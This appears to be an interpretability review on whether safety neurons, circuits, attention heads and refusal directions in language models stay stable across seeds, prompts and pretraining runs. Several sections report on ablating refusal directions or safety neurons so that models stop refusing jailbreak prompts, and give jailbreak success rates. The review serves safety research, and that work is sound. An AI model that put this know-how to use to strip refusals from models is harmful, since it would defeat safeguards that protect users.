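Integrated gradients rank edge A first, although patching edge B changes the outcome more. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges in the same order as patching when the outcome is a sum of separate contributions. In that case, adding up gradient times change along the whole path gives the total change in an edge's contribution, which is what patching measures. In a real network the contributions also interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there.

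Wu and colleagues tested the method, called CEAP, on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with the same three tasks. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. Circuits from CEAP were at least about as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so. They also reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so their stability didn't come from selecting irrelevant edges. With only four circuits per comparison, a small difference in the index means little. CEAP also can't remove variation in the exact patching effects, which comes from the model and the prompts.

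A very poor score on a single prompt can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's shortfall by dividing its effect by the full model's effect, so a small denominator can inflate the error, as it can for the share of safety recovered. They found the worst scores mainly on prompts where the full model's effect was small, and concluded that most of this variation is harmless.

### Prompts from different templates

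Better scores don't help if the model uses different components for differently worded prompts. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

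This seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, where paraphrasing changed circuits less than the other two kinds of variation. Averaging may explain the difference. Suppose a model uses ten edges for template A and ten others for template B. Any dataset with equal numbers of both templates will then give the same circuit of 20 edges, with a Jaccard index of 1 between repeats, although no prompt uses all 20. If the search keeps only ten edges, the mix of templates determines which ones it keeps. A high index can therefore result from using the same mix of templates each time, even if the model has no single circuit for the task.

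Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tried models trained to be sparse, which tend to have more compact circuits, but found no strong evidence that this solves the problem. In safety research, this could be a problem for studying jailbreaks. The components that produce refusals of plain harmful questions may not be the ones that matter when the same request comes inside a role-play, so researchers would need to run the search on both kinds of prompt.

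### Different edges, same performance

Two circuits can have different edges even when the model is doing the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some other text, and then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or sampled them in proportion to their frequency. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which repeatedly removes the edges whose patching changes the output least. Running it three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

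Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common tokens overlapped in function, although their structure suggested that each frequency band had a specialised circuit. The circuits had different edges, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. But when the researchers ran each circuit on tokens from every other band, edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on other bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also produced no sign of separate computations. Repeated searches within one band gave different edges that performed the same function.

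Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Depending on the model, the test used by Makou and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the circuit's own band, so it could have missed smaller advantages. As a positive control, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct interventions had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same tests found differences in both structure and function in those six models, so the method can detect specialisation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement was consistent with the copying results.

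Makou and colleagues varied token frequency and kept the form of the prompt fixed, so their result doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it does show that overlap alone can't settle the question. The most direct test would be to run the circuits from one group of templates on prompts from the other. If the circuits worked just as well, the model would not need a separate one for each group.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide how specific it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A claim about particular connections therefore needs a test that removes all the others. The problem is less serious for claims about neurons, because patching a neuron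 changes all of its outputs.

### Safety neurons with new seeds and new prompts

For safety neurons, the most direct evidence comes from Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*. They look for neurons that distinguish harmful from benign prompts in a finished model, then train only those neurons to make the model safer. The search takes four steps:

1. Record each neuron's highest activation over the tokens of each prompt.
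2. In every layer, train a linear probe to predict from these activations whether the prompt is harmful.
3. Standardise the probe's weights within the layer, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Keep the neurons with positive weights and standardised values above 3.

Behrouzi and colleagues repeated this in ten models, varying the probe's seed while holding the model and the prompts fixed. The Jaccard index averaged 0.768 and ranged from 0.633 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.905 for Llama-3.2-1B. For lists of equal size, 0.768 corresponds to an overlap of 87%. In a second test, they took the harmful prompts from two different datasets. The index averaged 0.902, or an overlap of 95%, and was at least 0.839 in every model.

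Both figures are far above chance, since these lists contain well under 1% of the neurons. Surprisingly, a new probe seed changed the list more than a new set of harmful prompts did. A probe with thousands of inputs can often separate two classes equally well with many different sets of weights. Simple gradient descent leaves part of each weight at its random starting value, so the seed affects which set it reaches. If that is the cause, the instability comes from the probe and is only weak evidence about the model. Starting every probe from zero, or averaging the weights over several seeds, should then remove most of it.

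Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the lower seed overlap mainly to redundant neurons and to neurons near the threshold. They could test the second explanation by checking whether the neurons that drop out had standardised weights only slightly above 3.

The stability across harmful datasets may also partly result from the design. Both searches used the same benign prompts, which came from a collection of reasoning questions. A neuron that responds to short requests but not to long reasoning problems would help the probe in both searches, even if it had nothing to do with harm. Changing the benign prompts as well would be a stricter test. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found less agreement between their identification datasets.

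A probe shows only that a neuron's activation predicts harmful prompts. The causal evidence in this study comes from the training that followed, in which updating the selected neurons reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 1.1%. The rate after training was 3.7% with a stricter threshold of 4 and 0.54% with a looser threshold of 2. If the standardised weights were normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would select about 2.3% of neurons and a threshold of 4 only 0.003%, so these lists probably differ greatly in size. Training with any of the three lists removed most successful attacks, so its success doesn't show which list is right. Training the same number of random neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

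### Attention heads chosen during training

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu et al., 2026) trains a small add-on that scales the output of some attention heads up or down, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It selects which 20% of the heads to adjust during this training, without first searching for safety-relevant ones, and adds random noise to each head's selection score so that different combinations are tried. The final list can therefore depend on the seed as well as on the prompts, of which there were as few as 30.

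The overlap expected by chance is much higher here than for safety neurons. Two random selections of 20% of the heads would be expected to share 20% of their heads, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. An index of 0.5 would mean that two runs shared 67% of their heads, which is clearly better than chance, but a third of each list would still change from run to run.

Comparing different selections of components shows that performance only loosely constrains which ones are chosen. The rejection rates below are averages over five models and nine kinds of attack, after training on 30 prompts.

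| Heads adjusted | Harmful prompts rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| 20%, chosen during training | 96.6% |
| 20%, chosen in advance by another method | 94.7% |
| All | 92.3% |

Choosing the heads during training worked best, but heads chosen by the other method still provided 93% of the improvement, and adjusting every head provided 83%. The add-on can use the selected heads to make the model refuse, but they aren't necessarily the heads that normally produce its refusals.

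### Refusal directions from 32 prompts

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Joad and colleagues estimated refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. They calculated each direction from only 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

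Whether this is low depends on how much the direction for a single set would change with new prompts. Let $D$ be the true distance between the two class averages and $s$ the typical distance of a prompt's activation from its class average. The squared error of an average over 32 prompts is about $s^2/32$, so the difference between two averages has a squared error of $s^2/16$. Two independent estimates of the same direction then have an expected cosine similarity of roughly

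$$\frac{D^2}{D^2 + s^2/16}.$$

If $s$ equals $D$, the similarity between two estimates of the same direction is 0.94, and 32 prompts per class are plenty. If $s$ is twice $D$, the similarity falls to 0.80. If $s$ is four times $D$, it is only 0.50, and the two estimates would differ as much as Joad and colleagues' categories do. Joad and colleagues therefore drew separate groups of 32 prompts per class, where they had enough data, to check how stable each direction was. Most of the directions also share a pool of benign prompts, so their errors are partly the same, which tends to raise the similarity between categories.

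The choice of prompts made little difference when Joad and colleagues added a direction to the activations. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The choice of prompts made a large difference when they removed a direction. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the models no longer refused.

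| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one set of prompts, range of 11 | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0% to 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction had an advantage, because the test prompts were also mixed and each of the other directions came from only one set. But a researcher who removed a direction found with one prompt set from Gemma might have concluded that refusal hardly depends on any single direction, while a researcher who used mixed prompts would have concluded the opposite. Adding the directions would not have revealed this difference, because they all work about equally well when added.

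### Methods that disagree about the number of components

Different methods don't even agree on roughly how many components are relevant to safety.

| Study | What puts a component on the list | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Its activation changes most after safety training | 5.7% of neurons in Llama-2-7b |
| Zhao et al. | Switching it off changes how the model processes harmful queries | under 1% |
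| Behrouzi and colleagues | A probe relies on it to recognise harmful prompts | about 0.3% of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B |
| Obidov and colleagues | Training finds it useful to adjust | 20% of attention heads |

The figure for Behrouzi and colleagues comes from an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B in which each selected neuron had its own update of 2,048 numbers. The updates contained 1.4 million numbers in total, so about 700 of the 262,144 neurons were selected.

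These sizes mostly reflect where the researchers set the cut-off. Chen and colleagues based theirs on patching results, while Obidov and colleagues fixed the share of heads in advance. Even a single method can give very different sizes in different models. When Behrouzi and colleagues applied the method of Zhao et al. to ten models, the neurons it tuned contained between 0.5% and 1.3% of the parameters in nine of them, but 15.6% in Phi-4-mini.

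A list of 0.3% of neurons and a list of 5.7% could still be compatible if the longer one contained the shorter. Even then, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.05, so containment is the better measure. Researchers can't calculate it from the published results in the table, because the studies used different models and count neurons differently. The methods probably disagree about more than size, because neurons from SN-Tune, the method of Zhao et al., restored little safety in the patching comparison described earlier. To find out how far the methods differ, researchers would need to run them on one model with the same prompts, keep the same number of neurons from each, and compare both the lists and the effects of patching them.

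## Do models pretrained from different seeds develop the same components?

Models pretrained from different seeds often develop components that do similar things, but not necessarily in the same places. In GPT-2 models, only a few percent of neurons have a clear counterpart in another model. Attention heads match well in some layers and poorly in others. A refusal direction from one model does almost nothing in another until researchers rotate it. Most of this evidence comes from small models that never learned to refuse requests.

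### Why neuron 512 has no counterpart by number

A block of neurons adds up what its neurons write to the residual stream. If neuron $k$ reads its input $x$ through the weights $w_k$, applies a fixed function $\phi$ and writes the vector $v_k$, the output of the block is

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\phi(w_k \cdot x).$$

An MLP layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so their order doesn't affect the output. If neurons 512 and 9,000 swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, but index 512 now refers to a different neuron. The number of possible orders for the 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7b has nearly 40,000 digits. Training doesn't favor any of these orders, so a neuron's role depends largely on its random starting weights.

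Comparing safety neurons by their index numbers is therefore meaningless for separately pretrained models. Shuffling the neurons within every layer of a safety-trained Llama-2-7b would not change its behaviour, but the new list of safety neurons would overlap with the original by little more than chance. The overlap of over 95% across fine-tuning seeds was possible only because those runs started from the same pretrained network.

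*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists several other changes that preserve a network's function. One can reorder the heads within a layer, or double the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron (which outputs zero for negative inputs) and halve its outgoing weights. The second change doubles the neuron's activation, so activation sizes aren't comparable between models either. The residual stream allows even more freedom, because one can rotate all its coordinates as long as everything that reads from it or writes to it rotates too. One can't rotate neurons like this, because the activation function $\phi$ acts on each of them separately.

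### Matching components by what they do

Researchers can instead match neurons by their activations. They run both models on the same text and correlate each neuron's activations in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Correlation ignores scale, so the doubling above doesn't affect the result. With too little text, though, the best of many candidates can look similar by chance. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. If none were related to a given neuron in another model, the best match over 100 independent tokens would still have a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.0004 over 100 million.

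Once every pair has a score, the researchers need a rule for choosing partners. Suppose two heads in model A have these similarities to two heads in model B:

| | Head B1 | Head B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Head A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Matching each head in model A to its most similar head in model B pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.85. Optimal one-to-one assignment, often computed with the Hungarian algorithm, uses each head only once and maximises total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.65. One-to-one assignment shows that model B has only one head of this kind, which best matching hides, but it also makes A1 look unstable even though B1 closely resembles it.

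A stricter test is whether matched components also have the same causal effect. McCann tested this on copies of a 104,448-parameter toy network, trained from different seeds to track nested brackets. After alignment, the effects of components in one copy had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the others, which means they accounted for less than half of the variation.

### Universal neurons

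*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. It found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, some switched off attention heads, and others made the model more or less certain about the next token.

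If safety neurons in Llama-2-7b were as likely to be universal as neurons in GPT-2, only 200 to 1,000 out of 20,000 would have a clear counterpart in another pretraining run. This is a rough guess, because GPT-2 is much smaller and has no safety training. Safety neurons could also be more universal than average, because they matter for behaviour that training rewards directly.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common during training, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% stayed universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them clearly worsened the models' predictions, so they aren't just neurons that happen to be easy to match. However, persistence within a run is much weaker evidence than recurrence in a new run, because successive checkpoints share most of their training.

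### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of attention heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They pretrained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, which differed in the number of layers (2, 4, 8 or 12) and heads, the optimiser, and whether the model had any neurons. Each configuration had 50 seeds, except the two with 12 layers, which had five each. The largest models had 124 million parameters.

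The researchers compared attention patterns, the tables of how much weight each token gives to itself and the tokens before it. These tables refer to the text and not to the model's internal coordinates, so they are directly comparable between models. To score a head $h$ in a reference model, the procedure takes four steps:

1. Run the reference model and another model on the same 100 prompts.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the pattern of $h$ and that of every head in the same layer of the other model, and average it over the prompts.
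3. Keep the highest average.
4. Repeat this for all the other models and average the results.

With $N$ models, a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$ and attention patterns $A$, the stability of head $h$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\,\max_{j}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the other models and $j$ over the heads in the same layer of model $n$.

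In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average stability score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

A score of 0.70 sounds higher than it is, because unrelated attention patterns rarely have a similarity of zero. Consider one head that attends equally to all tokens so far and another that attends only to the previous token. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

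$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T}{T}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Choosing the best of eight or sixteen candidates raises the baseline further. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that decline probably comes from the falling baseline.

The dip in stability in the middle layers may also partly reflect how similar the heads within each layer are. Heads in early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. If all eight heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, any of them will have a good match in another model, so high stability in layer 1 doesn't necessarily mean that each head there has its own counterpart. Subtracting the average similarity between different heads of the same layer would give a fairer comparison between layers.

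Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, made the heads more stable. Bali and colleagues compared the Adam optimiser with AdamW, a version with a separate weight-decay step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without neurons, but had little effect on shallow models with neurons. It left perplexity almost unchanged, so two training recipes can perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are. AdamW is already a common choice for large models.

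The researchers suspected that unchecked growth of the weights causes instability, because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. For the two-layer models it was always exactly 1 or −1, as it must be with only two data points.

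They also report that unstable heads become more influential in deeper layers. They measured influence by disabling one head at a time and recording the rise in perplexity, then correlated that rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative with depth. The finding is tentative because, with eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the pattern holds for safety behaviour, the heads that a safety study most needs to identify in deep layers could be the hardest to find again in a new model.

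The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar each pair of inputs looks inside each model, then compares the two models' sets of similarities. CKA and the cosine similarity used for the heads' attention patterns have different scales and baselines, so the size of the gap between them means little. Rotating one model's residual stream does not change CKA, so two models can score as nearly identical even if no direction in one corresponds to the same direction in the other.

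### The same head in a different layer

PolyPythias (2025) added pretraining runs with new seeds to Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to 50 runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used nine seeds of the smallest, 14-million-parameter model to study how models handle ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, the first word shows that the lamb is food. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" and followed them through 154 checkpoints per seed.

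Attention to the disambiguating word changed most at very similar times across seeds, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. The location varied more. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. If the split was five to four, these heads were in different layers in 20 of the 36 possible pairs of models. In those pairs, searching only the layer where one model's head was found would miss the other model's head.

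The evidence that these heads do the same thing is limited. Rivière and Trott disabled the two most relevant heads in the main Pythia-14M model, and performance fell by more than when they disabled other heads in the layer. They did not repeat this test on the nine seeds. The head with the strongest attention also attended mainly to the word immediately before. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of". Some of the matching heads in other seeds may likewise be simple previous-word heads, which would make the finding about location less relevant to disambiguation.

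### Directions that match after a rotation

McCann argues that directions in the residual stream appear to differ between seeds mostly because the models use different coordinates. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70m and from sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder detects which directions are present in an activation, and the decoder adds them back together.

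An autoencoder trained on one seed failed completely on another. Its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation between the two models. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' activations on the same tokens, one row per token, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\,\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As a simple example, if one model represents a feature by the direction (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0, but a quarter turn maps one exactly onto the other. After a single rotation of the whole stream, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other seed's activations, almost as much as one trained on that seed.

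The fitted rotations looked random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions, $\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With 512 dimensions, the expected distance from the identity is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and the distances for the fitted rotations were within 0.1% of that. Researchers add steering vectors to the stream to change a model's behaviour. When McCann moved these vectors to another seed without rotating them, they had the opposite of their intended effect.

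The decoder directions of different seeds seemed to match without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, which fits poorly with this account. After a random rotation, two directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04. If the autoencoders started from the same random values, directions that hardly moved during training would match simply because they started out the same. Either way, the failed reconstructions show that similar decoder directions don't guarantee that an autoencoder will work on another model.

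A rotation can map a refusal direction from one model to another, but it doesn't help transfer a list of neurons. Each neuron on the list must have its own counterpart in the other model, and most neurons in the GPT-2 study had none.

### Refusal after separate pretraining

There is very little evidence on safety-relevant components in independently pretrained models. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work had compared refusal within one pretraining run or between different kinds of model, but never between runs on the same data. Their study fills part of this gap, covering refusal directions but not safety neurons or safety heads, and its largest models have 1 billion parameters. Compute is a major obstacle, since a single pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours in a study they cite.

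Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same safety training. The table shows how strongly refusals of jailbreak prompts correlated between models, after correction for the noise in sampled answers.

| What two models share | All 25 datasets | Main dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data only | 0.811 | 0.814 |
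| Neither run nor data | 0.779 | not applicable |

The second row comes from repeating one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Because of small differences in how graphics processors round their calculations, a repeated run produced a model that agreed with the original only slightly more than a model from a new seed did. The seed alone therefore doesn't determine which model a pretraining run produces. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the data had no detectable effect on agreement.

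To compare mechanisms, Chang and colleagues estimated refusal directions in twelve models from the main dataset, covering three pretraining runs with four rounds of safety training each. Directions from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Directions from different pretraining runs averaged −0.021, about as expected for unrelated directions.

They then removed another model's direction from each model and measured how much its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell. The table gives this drop divided by the drop from removing the model's own direction, so 1 means an equal effect.

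| Source of the direction removed | Average | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, other safety-training seed | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Other pretraining run | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Other pretraining run, after rotation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| Other pretraining run, rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

The last row is needed as a control because a rotation has many adjustable numbers and might have produced an effective direction by itself. Without rotation, directions from other runs had almost no effect, so they did not show the reversal McCann saw with steering vectors.

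The twelve models come from only three pretraining runs, and each run received directions from one other run. The average effects after rotation for these three pairings were 0.77, 0.90 and 1.05. A t interval over the three values runs from 0.55 to 1.25, which is wide but clearly above the control. The interval is still somewhat too narrow, because each run appears in two of the pairings and the values are therefore not independent.

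Chang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction can be transported between models, but that the rotated direction has not been shown to be the receiving model's own. Some rotated directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the model's best candidates worked as well as the model's own direction, while others above 0.9 achieved only 59% to 79% of the effect. About half the activations used to fit the rotation came from the fixed text that surrounds every chat message. Without them, the alignment for models from one pretraining run dropped from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30.

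Another experiment avoids rotation by patching a single number per prompt. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far model O's activation pointed along O's refusal direction, in standard deviations from O's average. They set model M's activation to the same standardised value along M's own refusal direction. In the first three pairs of models, this raised the correlation between M's and O's refusals from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Two models from the same pretraining run have a correlation of about 0.98, so the patch closed roughly half the gap to that level. Over twelve ordered pairs, it closed 49% of the gap on average, with an interval over prompts from 47% to 52%. Giving M the values for the wrong prompts made agreement worse.

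This suggests that the models have functionally similar refusal directions that respond differently to individual prompts. The result depends on where one patches. It came from patching layer 13 at the last token of the prompt, whereas the same experiment in layer 11, two tokens from the end, closed only 3% of the gap.

A direction can agree across pretraining runs without representing what researchers think it does. Chang and colleagues also calculated a "harm direction" from activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. For 21 of the 25 datasets, its readings correlated at about 0.99 across pretraining seeds, higher than the refusal direction's did. But in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the last token explained at least 97% of the variation in the readings. Most harmful instructions in the sample ended in a word, and most harmless ones didn't. The readings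 agreed largely because every model had picked up this same difference in how the instructions ended.

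## Why can the identity of a small set of components vary while behaviour stays the same?

Repeated searches can return different components for at least four reasons, even if the model behaves the same each time. Some components may be almost equally important, so which ones are selected depends on chance. The network may have spare components that can do the same job. Several sets of components may meet the researchers' criteria equally well. Or the behaviour may depend on a direction to which many neurons contribute, so no single neuron matters much. More than one of these explanations can apply at once, but they imply different experimental results, and researchers can test for each.

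### Near-ties at the cut-off

Suppose a search keeps 20,000 neurons, with the same 16,000 selected in every run and the other 4,000 chosen at random from 8,000 nearly tied neurons. Two runs then share the 16,000 and, on average, 4,000 × 4,000/8,000 = 2,000 of the rest. The overlap is 18,000/20,000 = 90%, and the Jaccard index is 18,000/22,000 ≈ 0.82.

If a circuit has ten edges, of which four are fixed and six come from 12 near-tied edges, two runs share 4 + 6 × 6/12 = 7 edges on average. The overlap is then 70% and the Jaccard index is 7/13 = 0.54.

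A near-tied component has a 50% chance of being selected in both cases. The circuit looks less stable because near-ties fill 60% of its places but only 20% of the places in the longer list.

A single comparison between small circuits is also unreliable. In the ten-edge example, 28% of pairs overlap by 60% or less, and another 28% by 80% or more. For the longer list, the overlap is almost always within half a percentage point of 90%.

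Behaviour hardly changes when one near-tied component replaces another, because the two have nearly the same effect. More prompts can break the tie, but the number needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks. In the earlier example of two edges whose mean scores differ by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 770 prompts to rank them correctly in 97.5% of samples. If the gap were 0.005, it would take about 77,000, and knowing which edge scored higher would be of little use.

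To test for near-ties, researchers need to keep the components' scores as well as the list of selected components. If near-ties explain the variation, components that drop out between runs should have scores close to the cut-off, relative to the standard error of those scores. Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on their copying circuits by ranking the edges with a second method, EAP-IG. Between 59% and 84% of the edges that appeared for only one frequency band ranked beyond the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. In some models the typical such edge ranked just beyond the cut-off, which fits near-ties well. In others its rank was about three times the cut-off, so near-ties don't account for all the differences between the two methods.

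Another test is to count the components that all runs share. In the example with 20,000 neurons, five runs would share about 16,250 and ten runs about 16,008, so the count levels off near the 16,000 neurons that are fixed. *SafeNeuron* found a similar pattern when it identified safety neurons in a Llama 3 model separately for ten categories of harmful request. The share of neurons common to several categories fell as more categories were added, but levelled off after six or seven. This suggests a fixed core with a varying remainder, although the comparison changed the subject of the prompts and did not repeat the search on similar ones.

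### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose either of two attention heads, A or B, is enough to make a model refuse. ACDC drops whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, because refusal now depends on it. Two searches that test the heads in opposite orders will return different heads, but both circuits will produce refusal.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests the heads within each layer. The researchers ran ACDC several times on indirect object identification in GPT-2, changing only this order, which is arbitrary because the numbering of heads has no meaning. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. When the researchers set removed edges to zero instead of giving them activations from a corrupted prompt, the circuits had 2,195 edges on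 average, and 302 edges appeared in all of them.

Near-ties could also cause these differences. To distinguish near-ties from redundancy, researchers can disable the components separately and then together. If the separate effects add up to the joint effect, the components contribute independently. If disabling each one alone has almost no effect but disabling them together has a large effect, they are redundant.

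Chen, Jin and colleagues ran such a test on three edges that recurred in many of their circuits. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Testing only single edges would therefore have suggested that none of the three mattered. The three edges lie on one path from the input to the output, so a choice between parallel routes doesn't fully explain the result. Cutting such a path once would normally do as much damage as cutting it twice.

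The backup heads described earlier compensate only after another head has failed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that whole layers can also do this, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups. The paper also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the model's most probable next token. If disabling a head lowers that score, these layers may reduce it less, which would also look like compensation.

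*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. For each head it compared two quantities: the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, $\Delta DE$, and the change in the logit itself. The difference is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

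If disabling a head removes a direct contribution of 2.0 but the logit falls by only 0.6, the rest of the network has compensated for 1.4, which is called self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, although it was incomplete. It occurred even in the last layer, which has no later heads or neurons that could compensate. The normalisation step before the output, which rescales the whole residual stream, may account for those cases.

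Compensation changes which components rank highest. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference for refusal, and later heads make up for 70% of the loss when A is disabled. Head C adds 1 and has no backup. Disabling A lowers the logit difference by 0.9 and disabling C lowers it by 1, so C ranks first. If both heads start out disabled and the backups stay idle, restoring A adds 3 and restoring C adds 1, so A ranks first. A study that keeps only the top head would report C after a disabling experiment and A after a restoring one.

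Restoring also favours components late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Breaking either component stops the behaviour. Restoring the neuron brings the behaviour back, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects the head's output, but restoring the head alone does not. Breaking therefore identifies both components and restoring identifies only the neuron, so the Jaccard index between the two sets is 0.5 even without noise.

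Developers can also create redundancy deliberately. *SafeNeuron* freezes the safety neurons it identifies, then applies DPO to the remaining parameters so that they have to learn safe behaviour too. The table shows how many of 313 jailbreak prompts produced harmful output from models trained this way and from models trained with ordinary DPO.

| Model | Training | Before removing safety neurons | After removing them |
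|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary DPO | 0 | 255 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SafeNeuron | 0 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary DPO | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeNeuron | 1 | 20 |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary DPO | 0 | 23 |
| Gemma-7B | SafeNeuron | 0 | 23 |

The two Qwen models were equally safe on the ordinary test but differed greatly in how much they depended on the listed neurons. In the other two models, the extra training made almost no difference. Three rounds of the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B reduced the number of harmful outputs after neuron removal from 279 to 158, which is still half of the prompts.

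### Several circuits can meet the same criteria

More prompts can separate near-tied components, but they don't help if two circuits meet every criterion exactly. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. If $y = abx$, for example, data on $x$ and $y$ determine the product $ab$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, so $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ fit as well as $a = 1$ and $b = 6$.

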